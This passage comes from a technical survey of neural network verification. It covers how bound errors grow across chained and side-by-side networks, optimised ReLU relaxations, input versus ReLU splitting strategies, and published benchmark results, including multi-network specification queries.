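Le and colleagues also measured the effect of a box at the input of their decoder. The largest decoder reads 256 complex numbers, or symbols, from the radio channel. After the receiver's corrections, every symbol is still rotated by the same small unknown angle. A box around each symbol gives 512 independent intervals, which allow every symbol to rotate by a different angle. They compared this with a version that puts the rotation in front of the decoder as a linear layer, whose two inputs are the real and imaginary parts of the rotation. Both versions keep separate intervals for random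 noise.

On the largest decoder, the shared rotation lowered the median certified bound on the average pixel error from 0.46 to 0.27. For angles up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 192 cases with the shared rotation and 19 with the boxes. The upstream part of this query is linear, so keeping the relation loses no accuracy. A generator with many unstable ReLUs would need relaxations of its own, and the gain could be smaller.

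### A chain of tent maps

Some error remains even when the interface is a single number, with no relation between values to lose. The tent map from the previous section, T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), maps [0, 1] onto itself, so the true output range is [0, 1] for any number of copies in series.

A common rule for the lower line, which the DeepPoly method uses, sets α to 1 when u is at least −ℓ and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the two lines. In the first copy only ReLU(x − 1/2) is unstable, with limits −1/2 and 1/2. Its upper line is x/2 and its lower line, with α = 1, is x − 1/2. The bounds on T are then

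T ≥ 2x − 4(x/2) = 0, and T ≤ 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x ≤ 2.

The computed range is 0 to 2. The second copy takes this range as input and gives −2 to 2. In the third copy ReLU(x) is unstable as well, and from then on both limits double with every copy.

| Copies in series | Interval bounds | Linear bounds, α = 0 or 1 | Linear bounds, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −6 to 4 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
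| 3 | −14 to 8 | −4 to 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | −30 to 16 | −8 to 8 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | −2,046 to 1,024 | −512 to 512 | 0 to 1 |

If the verifier carries the linear bounds all the way back to x with the same slopes, it gets the same ranges for the first four copies, so boxing does not cause the values in the third column.

The recurrence applies to this example with K = 2, the steepest slope of T. The error e_k is 1, 2, 4 and 8 after one to four copies. The error r that each copy adds by itself is 1, 1, 3 and 7. For example, the fourth copy receives the interval from −4 to 4. T actually ranges from −6 to 1 there, but the computed range is −8 to 8, so the upper bound is 7 too high. The recurrence allows errors of up to 3, 7 and 15 at the last three copies, so it overstates the error by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9.

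Changing one slope removes all of it. With α = 1/2 in the first copy, the upper bound becomes

T ≤ 2x − 2(x − 1/2) = 1.

The computed range is exactly 0 to 1, so the next copy starts from the same range and the calculation repeats. K is still 2, but with r = 0 there is no error to amplify.

### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

In the first tent map, the upper bound as a function of α is the larger of 2 − 2α and 2α. At α = 1, the bound is 2 and its slope is 2, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 moves α to 0.8 and the bound to 1.6. A second step moves them to 0.6 and 1.2. The minimum is at α = 1/2.

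The method known as α-CROWN does this for all unstable ReLUs at once. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses such a gradient procedure to tighten the bounds inside branch and bound on GPUs. In the version that Le and colleagues describe, the verifier first computes interval bounds for every layer and picks starting slopes. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Back-substitute through the network to get new limits for each layer, using the current slopes.
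2. Work out how the final bound changes with each slope.
3. Move every slope a small step in the direction that tightens the final bound, and reset any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1.

Each round requires a full set of backward passes. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier can stop at any point and still have a correct bound.

Optimised slopes help most when the networks are in one query. α,β-CROWN adjusts the bounds of the intermediate layers and the final bound together, as Kaulen and colleagues note. In a joint query, the slopes in an upstream generator can therefore be optimised for the property at the end of the downstream network. If the generator is bounded first, its slopes can only tighten the separate bounds on each interface value, and the best slopes for those bounds may be poor for the combination of those values that the downstream network computes.

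### A limit for relaxations of single neurons

Even optimal slopes cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over [ℓ, u]. Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of fast verifiers, including those based on duality, can at best match the bound that the triangles give. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

They then measured how much the barrier matters by solving the triangle problem exactly, with a linear program for every neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives results for MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The figures are upper limits on the share of test images that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong, except in the last column, which gives the range an exact solver found for the true share when given an hour per query.

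| Training | Change per pixel | Fast linear bounds | Best triangle bounds | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16% to 13.48% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25% to 34.37% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |

For the normally trained network, even the best triangle bounds overestimate the share by a factor of about two. The barrier hardly matters for the network with certified training. Both are single networks with only two hidden layers. A series of networks is deeper, so the recurrence suggests the gap would widen.

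The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat a neuron as a function of its weighted sum z. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show what these relaxations miss, using a neuron of the same form as c in the interface example. When a and b each lie between 0 and 1, the triangle for c = ReLU(a + b − 1.5) has the upper line c ≤ (a + b)/4. At a = 1 and b = 0, this allows c to be 0.25, although its true value is 0. The inequality c ≤ b/2 holds everywhere on the box and excludes that point, but no triangle contains it because it depends on b alone and not on z.

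This gap can grow with the number of values at the interface. In another of their examples, a neuron adds up n inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the sum is zero and so is the ReLU's output, but the triangle allows an output of n/2. The taxiing generator passes 128 pixels to its controller, and with that many inputs the triangle would allow an output of 64. Real weights will seldom produce such a large gap.

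*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds inequalities of this kind into a fast propagation method, which proved more than the best possible triangle method in its experiments. Splitting the query is the usual way to reduce the remaining error because, as Li and colleagues explain, relaxations tighten as the region shrinks.

### Measurements of joint and stage-by-stage bounding

The most direct comparison comes from Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They started from the method that Katz, Corso and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft, in which a generator produces the camera image and a controller steers. That method divides the possible states (position and heading) into a grid of cells and handles one time step at a time:

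1. For each cell, a verifier computes an interval for the steering command.
2. A separate calculation combines this interval with the interval for the state to get an interval for the next state.
3. The method marks every cell that the result touches and starts again from those cells.

Cai and colleagues call the looseness of steps 1 and 2 the one-step error. It arises because the calculation treats the steering command and the state as independent, although the command depends on the state. The multi-step error comes from step 3, which rounds the result outward to whole cells. They reduced the one-step error by analysing the aircraft's motion together with the networks ("composition"), and the multi-step error by analysing two or more time steps as a single large network ("unrolling").

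| Taxiing aircraft | Cells reachable after 2 steps, from one cell | Cells reachable in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-by-stage method | 55 | 661 |
| Composition, 1 step | 40 | 383 |
| Composition, 2 steps unrolled | 25 | 240 |

The stage-by-stage method's long-run set has 661 cells, 175% more than the two-step version's 240. In a variant with cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step version could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The drop from 661 to 383 cells combines two changes, because the composed version also replaced interval outputs with an exact analysis of the networks. The drop from 383 to 240 reflects unrolling alone, which raised the total time from 51 to 3,955 machine-hours.

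Cai and colleagues first tried a form of composition that needed less computation, in which α,β-CROWN bounded the aircraft's motion as an extra layer. This failed because the motion contains a tangent, which is infinite at 90 degrees. The initial loose bounds on the steering angle extended past that point, so the next state had infinite bounds. Loose bounds at one interface in a joint query can therefore make the whole calculation useless if the next function is steep enough.

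Their other system is a car that must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its motion is linear, so here α,β-CROWN could bound the generator, the controller and the motion together. The table shows how many of 10,000 cells it proved safe. The bottom row counts the cells in which simulations found no collision, which is the most any method could prove safe.

| Steps unrolled | Convolutional, 20 Hz | Convolutional, 10 Hz | Convolutional, 5 Hz | Transformer, 10 Hz |
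|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 390 | 2,859 | 390 |
| 2 | 384 | 2,892 | 5,883 | 2,890 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 5,739 | 6,035 | 5,707 |
| No collision in simulation | 6,537 | 6,479 | 6,383 | 6,483 |

With one step at 20 Hz, the method could not prove any cell safe, even those where the car is nearly stationary and far from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 metres long. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 0.015 metres in one control step, but rounding outward can still add the whole neighbouring cell. Over many steps, the computed set grows until it reaches the obstacle. This resembles the K = 1 case of the recurrence, where the error is roughly the number of interfaces times the error at each.

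The same reasoning explains why a slower controller is easier to verify, because at 5 Hz the method rounds a quarter as often as at 20 Hz. The 5 Hz controller was slightly worse, though, and simulations found collisions in 4.4% more cells.

For the 10 Hz convolutional controller, going from one step to three raised the total time from 125 to 374 hours and multiplied the number of proved cells by almost 15. For the transformer, the same change raised the total time from 2,631 to 3,609 hours. Longer unrolling was impractical because the combined network became too slow to verify. These results measure the effect of rounding to a grid, which is cruder than a tight box at the interface, so a stage-by-stage method without a grid might lose less precision.

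### Controllers that run for many steps

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a yearly friendly competition for verifying systems with neural network controllers, in which four tools were tested on 12 benchmarks in 2026. Several benchmarks remain hard even though the controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may come from the repeated interaction between the network and the system's state, and that frequent control steps may make the bounds looser.

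One example is CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers up to 10 seconds, so the query contains about 500 copies of the controller in series. Only CORA proved the property, and only after each side of the starting region was shrunk to 40% of its length. On a spacecraft docking task with 40 control steps, simulations looked stable, but the set CORA computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of that task to its nonlinear safety condition.

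The number of network copies is by itself a poor predictor of bound error. An adaptive cruise control benchmark has 50 control steps, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved it in under four seconds. A drone benchmark also has 50 steps, but JuliaReach could prove it only from a starting region 100 times narrower in each direction, and CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 subregions and almost an hour.

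Training also makes a large difference. A robot navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. JuliaReach verified the robust controller in 7.6 seconds but could not verify the ordinary one. The two queries have the same size and number of steps, so the difference comes from the weights, which determine how much each copy of the network amplifies the error it receives and how many of its ReLUs are unstable.

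These tools keep relations across the interface instead of simply enclosing the state in a box at every step. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds for the controller with polynomial descriptions of the system's motion. Keeping these relations slows error growth but does not stop it.

### Networks side by side

Error does not pass between networks that are side by side, but the verifier can still lose relations between their outputs. The clearest case is a pair of identical copies. Let both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval bounds give −1 to 1. Linear bounds subtract the lower line of one copy from the upper line of the other:

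(x + 1)/2 − αx.

At x = 0 this is 1/2 for every α, so neither a choice of slope nor the full triangle relaxation can bring the bound below 1/2. The remaining error equals the triangle gap −ℓu/(u − ℓ). A query that compares a network with a copy of itself can start with this kind of error at every pair of unstable ReLUs, even when the true difference is zero. Only a method that considers both neurons together can remove the error without splitting. One split is enough in this example, because fixing the phase of one copy's ReLU also fixes the other's.

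Linear bounds can preserve part of the relation between a detector and a checked network because the bounds on both are expressions in the same x. In the toy stop-sign query, f(x) = ReLU(x) must be at least 0.8 whenever g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0.5, for x between −2 and 2, and the intervals at the root left this undecided. The upper line for g is (x + 2)/4, which reaches 0.5 only if x ≥ 0, so the verifier can discard the negative half of the region and compute the bounds again. The new upper line is x/2, which reaches 0.5 only if x ≥ 1. There f is at least 1, so the verifier proves the property without splitting.

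Kaulen and colleagues describe Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN. It also discards parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample, then uses what remains to tighten the bounds of intermediate layers. The gain, like that from the ReLU split in the toy query, is likely to be much smaller with thousands of pixels than with a single input.

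## Choosing whether to branch on inputs or on ReLUs

A verifier that cannot prove a query from the root bound must choose between splitting the input region and fixing unstable ReLUs. The better choice depends mostly on how many inputs vary, and adding a network can change that number greatly.

### What each kind of split costs

Cutting the range of each of d inputs into m parts produces m^d boxes. Ten parts on each of four inputs make 10,000 boxes, which a GPU verifier can process in one batch. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel MNIST image once makes 2^784 boxes, about 10^236. ReLU splitting produces at most 2^u subproblems for u unstable ReLUs, however many inputs there are.

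Halving each of d inputs k times gives 2^(kd) boxes, while splitting u unstable ReLUs gives at most 2^u subproblems, so the comparison is between kd and u. For a query with four inputs and 300 unstable ReLUs, halving each input five times gives 2^20 boxes, or about a million, far fewer than the 2^300 subproblems possible under ReLU splitting. For a driving network and a stop-sign detector with 100 unstable ReLUs between them, ReLU splitting gives at most 2^100 subproblems, which is still far fewer than the boxes produced by halving every pixel once. Verifiers usually stay far below these worst cases.

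ReLU splitting is sure to end, since no branch can be longer than u splits. Input splitting may never finish, as Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show with a network that computes the larger of two numbers x and y as

x + ReLU(y − x), for x and y between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network computes max(x, y) with a single ReLU, and the property to verify is that its output never exceeds 1. On a box where x and y both lie between 1 − h and 1, linear bounds give an upper limit of 1 + h/2. Halving the box's width halves the excess over 1 but never removes it, so a verifier that branches only on inputs will run forever. Branching on the ReLU proves the property at once, because the output is x in one subproblem and y in the other, and both are at most 1.

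Input splitting works if the property allows outputs up to 1.01. The verifier then needs h ≤ 0.02, which takes six halvings of each input near the corner where x = y = 1. How well input splitting works therefore depends on how much slack the property has.

### Few inputs or many

If a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to d inputs with equal ranges, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 12.5% for four inputs and 0.06% for 784.

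A generator in front of the checked network can therefore make input splitting practical. The generator for the taxiing aircraft has only four inputs, so each split noticeably narrows the ranges inside the generator. The ranges of the image pixels narrow too, which tightens the bounds in the controller. The grid of positions and headings in that work is already an input split, made before the verifier starts. A larger controller makes each input box slower to bound but adds no inputs to split. The main risk is a generator whose output changes steeply with its inputs, because it may need many splits before the pixel ranges are small enough to be useful.

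A detector beside the checked network doesn't have this advantage, because both networks read raw pixels. An autoencoder doesn't either, because the query still starts from the pixels even if the autoencoder compresses the image to a few values in the middle.

Input splitting suits side-by-side queries only if few inputs vary, for example when the property concerns a small patch of the image or when the networks take only a few measurements as input. In a monotonicity check on a credit model with ten risk factors, the two applicants have the same values for nine factors and differ in one, so 11 inputs vary independently. If the merged file gives each copy its own ten inputs and links them with constraints, the verifier may split all 20.

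### How a ReLU split enters bound propagation

Fixing a ReLU to on makes it linear and also requires its pre-activation value z to be at least zero, which constrains the input. Ordinary bound propagation cannot use this constraint. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that α,β-CROWN now uses to include it.

The toy stop-sign query, with f(x) = ReLU(x), g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and x between −2 and 2, shows how it works. In the subproblem where g's ReLU is on, x − 1 ≥ 0, and the verifier needs to show that f(x) ≥ 0.8. It keeps the root limits of −2 and 2 for f's ReLU and proceeds as follows:

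1. Replace f's ReLU by its lower line, f(x) ≥ αx.
2. Subtract β(x − 1), where β is any number that is not negative. Since x − 1 ≥ 0 in this subproblem, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so it remains a valid lower bound.
3. Minimise the result, (α − β)x + β, over the whole box from −2 to 2. The minimum is β − 2|α − β|.
4. Adjust α and β by gradient steps to raise this minimum.

With α = 1, the bound is −2 for β = 0, −0.5 for β = 0.5, and 1 for β = 1, and it falls for larger β. The best value, 1, is the true minimum of f in this subproblem, and it proves the property there. Without β, the best bound is 0. The split in the detector has tightened the bound on the driving network, although the verifier never updated the limits on f's ReLU.

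For a ReLU fixed to off, the verifier adds βz instead of subtracting it. In a deeper network, it makes this adjustment when back-substitution reaches the split ReLU's layer, then continues towards the input. Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the same limits on the hidden neurons.

The method also detects contradictions between splits. Suppose the verifier fixes g's ReLU to on and f's ReLU to off, which requires x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0. With the same β for both splits, the adjustment is −β(x − 1) + βx = β, so the bound rises without limit as β grows. This can happen only if no input satisfies both conditions, so the verifier can discard the subproblem. Multi-network queries can contain many such contradictions because the states of one network's ReLUs restrict those of the other. Bound propagation without β misses many of them, so a search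 that relies on it is incomplete unless it adds a slower check.

Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness queries for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, with a limit of one hour per query. The table gives averages.

| Bounding method | How it picks ReLUs | Branches | Time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| Bound propagation without β | – | 119,523 | 695 | 17% |
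| Bound propagation with β | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |
| Bound propagation with β | FSB | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |

The figures in the first two rows come from the papers that introduced those verifiers, so hardware may explain part of the difference in time. The linear programs took about two seconds per branch, and bound propagation with β took about half a millisecond. The slower verifier explored few branches largely because it ran out of time, so a low branch count alone doesn't mean the search was good.

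### Which ReLU to split first

Computing the exact benefit of every possible split would take too long, so verifiers estimate it. BaBSR makes a quick estimate for every unstable ReLU. FSB takes the best few candidates from BaBSR and runs bound propagation on each. On the network in the table, FSB reduced the number of branches by 59% and the time by almost half. On a deeper network, it reduced the branches from 205 to 41, but the time only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds.

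A rough version of the estimate multiplies a ReLU's triangle gap by the weight on its output in the property. A ReLU with a gap of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.05, while one with a gap of 0.1 and a weight of 2 scores 0.2, so the verifier splits on the latter first.

In a multi-network query the ReLUs of all the networks compete on the same score, provided the verifier reduces the property to a single number. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe the usual way of doing this, which is to take the maximum when only one of several conditions has to hold. For the toy query this number is

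max(0.5 − g(x), f(x) − 0.8),

and the property holds if it is always positive. The order of splitting matters even here. One split on g's ReLU was enough to prove the property with interval bounds, but splitting f's ReLU first closes only the subproblem in which f is off, and the other one needs a further split on g.

### Early splits in a series

In a chain of four tent maps, the simple linear bounds from the previous section give the last copy an output range of −8 to 8 instead of 0 to 1. Splitting on the one unstable ReLU in the first copy makes that copy linear in each branch, and its output range becomes exactly 0 to 1. If the verifier then recomputes the later bounds, each later copy gets the range the copy before it previously had, and the final range shrinks to −4 to 4.

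Fixing the two ReLUs in the last copy instead leaves a final range of −6 to 1, because that copy still receives inputs from −4 to 4. The upper limit is exact, but the lower limit is worse than after the early split. Late splits remove the error that the last network adds, but not the error already in its input bounds.

However, Zhou and colleagues explain that verifiers normally compute the bounds on hidden neurons only once, at the root, because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs. The method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) updates only the bounds of the neuron it splits. An upstream split still affects the final bound through the multiplier β, but the triangle relaxations in the downstream network keep their original size. Heuristics that score a split with the later bounds held fixed are therefore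 likely to undervalue ReLUs in the first network of a series. Input splitting avoids this problem if the verifier reruns bound propagation on each box.

### Using splits to tighten other bounds

Clip-and-Verify updates the bounds on hidden neurons with less computation. Bound propagation has already bounded each ReLU's pre-activation value from above by a linear function of the input. If a split fixes the ReLU to on, this upper bound must be at least zero, which gives a linear constraint on the input. Zhou and colleagues use these constraints in two ways.

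"Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and their sum must be at least 1.5, each must be at least 0.5. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. For a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for rerunning bound propagation.

"Complete clipping" keeps the box unchanged and computes the bounds of chosen neurons under the constraint itself. With one constraint, the verifier again needs the best value of a single multiplier, which it can find exactly by sorting. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Each round took 0.0028 seconds in the reported test, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver that reached similar accuracy.

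The difference between relaxed and complete clipping matters for networks that read pixels. Suppose a split in a detector implies that the 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, add up to at least 392. Relaxed clipping cannot tighten the pixel bounds, because any single pixel can still be 0 if the others make up the total. But if a neuron in the driving network has the pre-activation value "sum of pixels minus 300", complete clipping raises its lower bound from −300 to 92, which makes the neuron stable. Real neurons will seldom match a split this closely, though a detector and a checked network may respond to some of the same features.

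Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on three competition benchmarks solved by input splitting. Of the three, the Lyapunov benchmark is the closest to a multi-network query. The network V from the control example is a Lyapunov function, which means its score must fall at every step.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov functions | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
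| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Learned database components (nn4sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Each cell gives the number of subproblems and the total time on the queries that the verifier proved. On the Lyapunov benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but almost doubled the time. In a description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the tool's developers say that the framework can reduce both problem size and running time by over 50% on Lyapunov queries, but the benchmark results support this only for problem size.

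Clipping helps more on harder control queries. On a Lyapunov query for a two-dimensional quadrotor model, the verifier reached the three-day time limit without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, using 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, using 1.1 billion. When the query covered a larger region, the verifier finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

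### Cutting the input region at an angle

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, combines the two kinds of split. It cuts the input region along the line or plane where a chosen ReLU changes state, instead of parallel to an axis. In the maximum example, it cuts along x = y. DCut rotates the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut, uses small linear programs to find the limits of each part, and runs ordinary bound propagation on that part.

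For a ReLU deeper in the network, the verifier has only linear lower and upper bounds on z, so it splits the input region into up to three parts. In one, the lower bound is positive and the ReLU is on. In another, the upper bound is negative and the ReLU is off. In the third, its state remains unknown. Because of this third part, the search is not guaranteed to terminate.

In 93.5% of queries on the five-input aircraft networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an older tool that halves one input at a time. In one query DCut needed 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal needed 621,592. In another, DCut needed 64 and ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of queries, because its linear programs take a long time to solve. Hjort and Rezine suspect that angled cuts help most when the property depends on a strong correlation between inputs. Comparisons between two copies of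 a network may depend on such a correlation, but the experiments did not include any of these comparisons.

### Learning from closed subproblems

NeuralSAT borrows a technique from solvers for logic problems. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction or a proof, NeuralSAT looks for a small part of the combination that is responsible and stores a rule, called a conflict clause, that excludes it. In the toy query, the contradiction between "g on" and "f off" becomes the clause "g is off or f is on". A clause that involves two ReLUs excludes a quarter of all activation patterns, so the solver doesn't have to find the same conflict again elsewhere in the search.

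*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* gives an example with four hidden ReLUs. Tighter bounds show that one is always on, and the solver splits on another. It immediately proves the "off" subproblem, by a margin of 0.0001, and records that this ReLU must be on in any counterexample. VeriStable, which extends NeuralSAT, can also restart the search in a different order while keeping its clauses. The paper reports that VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, but this is the combined effect of detecting stable neurons, parallel search and restarts.

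Conflict clauses could be especially useful when a query contains copies of one network. If a clause follows from the network and its input region alone, it also holds for every other copy with the same input region.

### Layers that are not ReLUs

Multi-network queries often contain nonlinear functions besides ReLUs, such as a sigmoid at the end of a generator, the squares in a reconstruction error, or the sines and products in a system's equations of motion. Fixing every ReLU does not make such a query linear.

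GenBaB, the framework that Shi and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, splits the input range of any nonlinear function. For x² between −1 and 1, the best parallel lines above and below the curve have a vertical gap of 1. Splitting at 0 reduces the gap to 1/4 on each side, and each further halving divides it by four. The gap never reaches zero, so no fixed number of splits guarantees that the search ends. Because the midpoint is not always the best place to split, GenBaB computes good splitting points for each function in advance and stores them in a table. Building the table took between 49 and 761 seconds per model.

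GenBaB also improves the scoring. Shi and colleagues argue that BaBSR, when applied to general functions, discards too much of the estimate before reaching the input. Their heuristic keeps those terms and uses stored linear bounds to propagate them directly to the input. On a network with sine functions, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 queries without branching and 9 with a generalised BaBSR. The new heuristic raised this to 56, and adding the precomputed cutting points raised it to 60.

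Splitting only the ReLUs can prove almost as many queries as splitting all nonlinear functions. On a small image transformer, it proved 47 of the 67 queries that could hold, while splitting all nonlinear functions proved 49. On a power-grid benchmark, where the verified system combines a network with the grid's physical equations, α,β-CROWN proved 16 of 22 queries without branching. ReLU-only splitting proved 18 or 21, depending on the heuristic, and GenBaB proved all 22.

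Branching may not help if the root bound is very loose. On one nine-layer sigmoid network, GenBaB verified 62 queries, the same number as α,β-CROWN without branching. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds were too loose on the remaining queries. The same could happen with a long series of networks, where the bound error has grown before branching begins.

### A rule for choosing

The following rule combines these results, but its thresholds are rough because no published experiment varies the number of inputs and the number of unstable ReLUs separately on multi-network queries.

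1. Count the inputs that vary independently, and count an input shared by several networks once.
2. If about six or fewer vary, start with input splitting. It works for any layer type that the verifier can bound. To estimate the cost, take a few small boxes from the hardest parts of the region and keep halving them until bound propagation proves them. If this takes k halvings per input, 2^(kd) is a cautious estimate of the number of boxes.
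3. If hundreds or thousands vary, split ReLUs, and use general branching if the query also contains sigmoids, products or similar functions.
4. In between, compare kd with the unstable count and give both strategies a short trial. Some tools mix them. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, and CORA splits both at once.
5. If the property has almost no slack, prefer ReLU splits even with few inputs, because input splitting may not finish.
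6. Turn on relaxed clipping in either case, since it adds little work. Try complete clipping when the search reaches millions of subproblems, and judge it by the time saved.

| Query | Inputs that vary | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Generator followed by a taxiing controller | 4 | Inputs |
| Controller with a safety certificate | 2 to 6 | Inputs |
| Two copies of a ten-factor credit model | 11 | Try both |
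| Image network beside a detector | Hundreds or more | ReLUs |
| Image network beside an autoencoder with squared error | Hundreds or more | ReLUs and squares |

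## How far queries with a detector or autoencoder as specification have scaled

In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed specification networks for queries like those in the last two rows of the table above, which pair an image network with a detector or an autoencoder. Theirs is the only study described here that runs such queries. Later experiments cover two related cases, the equivalence of two networks and a classifier whose input comes from a generator.

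### The 2022 experiments

Xie and colleagues used MNIST and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 types of sign, of which they used ten. With their modified version of Marabou they checked three properties:

1. Class detector: if g recognises an image as class c, then f must classify it as c.
2. Autoencoder: if g reproduces the image to within ε at every pixel and f chooses class c, then f's confidence must exceed δ. Confidence here is the score for c minus the sum of the other scores divided by the number of classes.
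3. Equivalence: no output of f may differ from the same output of g by more than ε.

None of the three properties limits the input to images near a particular photograph, so the search covers every possible image. The second property uses the autoencoder to narrow the search to realistic images. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this set the data manifold and considers it crucial to most attempts to define correct behaviour.

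Xie and colleagues limit the largest pixel error instead of the sum of all errors, so the autoencoder condition adds no ReLUs. On a 196-pixel image, it takes 392 linear inequalities, two per pixel.

The experiments used ten values of ε and 20 of δ for the autoencoder property, ten values of ε for equivalence, and ten classes for the detector. With two datasets and five sets of trained networks, this makes 5 × 2 × (200 + 10 + 10) = 2,200 tasks. Each task had a limit of 1,800 seconds on a laptop with a 1.8 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory.

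| Property | Dataset | Pixels | Hidden ReLUs, f + g | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class detector | MNIST | 784 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 50 | 49 counterexamples, 1 timeout |
| Autoencoder | MNIST | 196 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1,000 | all counterexamples |
| Equivalence | MNIST | 784 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 50 | all counterexamples |
| Class detector | GTSRB | 256 | 36 + 15 = 51 | 50 | all proved |
| Autoencoder | GTSRB | 256 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1,000 | all counterexamples |
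| Equivalence | GTSRB | 256 | 105 + 105 = 210 | 50 | all counterexamples |

These networks and images are tiny. Xie and colleagues shrank the MNIST images from 28 × 28 pixels to 14 × 14 for the autoencoder property, and all the traffic signs to 16 × 16, "to keep the verification tractable". The autoencoder tasks make up 91% of the total. Each has 20 hidden ReLUs, and therefore at most about a million activation patterns. A naive solver that spent ten milliseconds on the linear program for each pattern would finish one task within about three hours.

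The autoencoder made the counterexamples more realistic. With it in the MNIST property, the counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show look like digits. When they removed it, the solver returned random noise, and they could not find any counterexample that resembled the original data.

The solver proved only 50 of the 2,200 tasks (2.3%), all of them class-detector tasks on traffic signs. In the published version of the paper, Xie and colleagues say they believe the property held vacuously because the images were so coarse that the detector never recognised its class. If so, each proof needed only the detector, which has 15 hidden ReLUs and at most 32,768 activation patterns, and no proof in the study depended on both networks.

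### Why the counterexamples reveal little about proofs

With 120 ReLUs, a solver can reach a counterexample by fixing at most 120 of them, but in the worst case, proving that none exists requires closing 2^120 branches, about 10^36.

Many of the 2022 properties were also easy to violate. Equivalence fails if any output of the two networks differs by more than ε on a single image, and separately trained networks probably differ by that much on most images. Xie and colleagues attribute the large number of counterexamples to having done nothing during training to make the networks satisfy the properties. They wanted to show that an existing solver could handle such queries and that the counterexamples would be more useful, and they state that they were not interested in "how well it scales to huge networks".

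*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer version of the solver that, like the 2022 prototype, accepts several networks in one query. At each search state, it now minimises the total violation of the ReLU constraints and reruns linear bound propagation with the latest bounds. One preprocessing step is about 60 times faster, and another change cuts the running time of the linear solver by more than half. By default, Marabou's parallel mode splits inputs only if there are ten or fewer, so it would split ReLUs on all the queries in the table above.

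None of the studies described here reruns the 2022 queries on a current solver. Xie and colleagues published their networks and data, so a user could do this. The timeout and the 50 proofs would be the most informative to rerun first.

### Equivalence of two networks

The largest network pairs come from equivalence checking, where the reference network serves as the specification and the checked network is a pruned copy of it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* introduces the equivalence checker VeryDiff and compares it with general solvers run on the two networks merged into one.

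VeryDiff bounds the difference between the two networks directly, layer by layer, as well as bounding each network. Let x and y be the values that enter the same layer of the two networks, with weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂. The difference after the layer is

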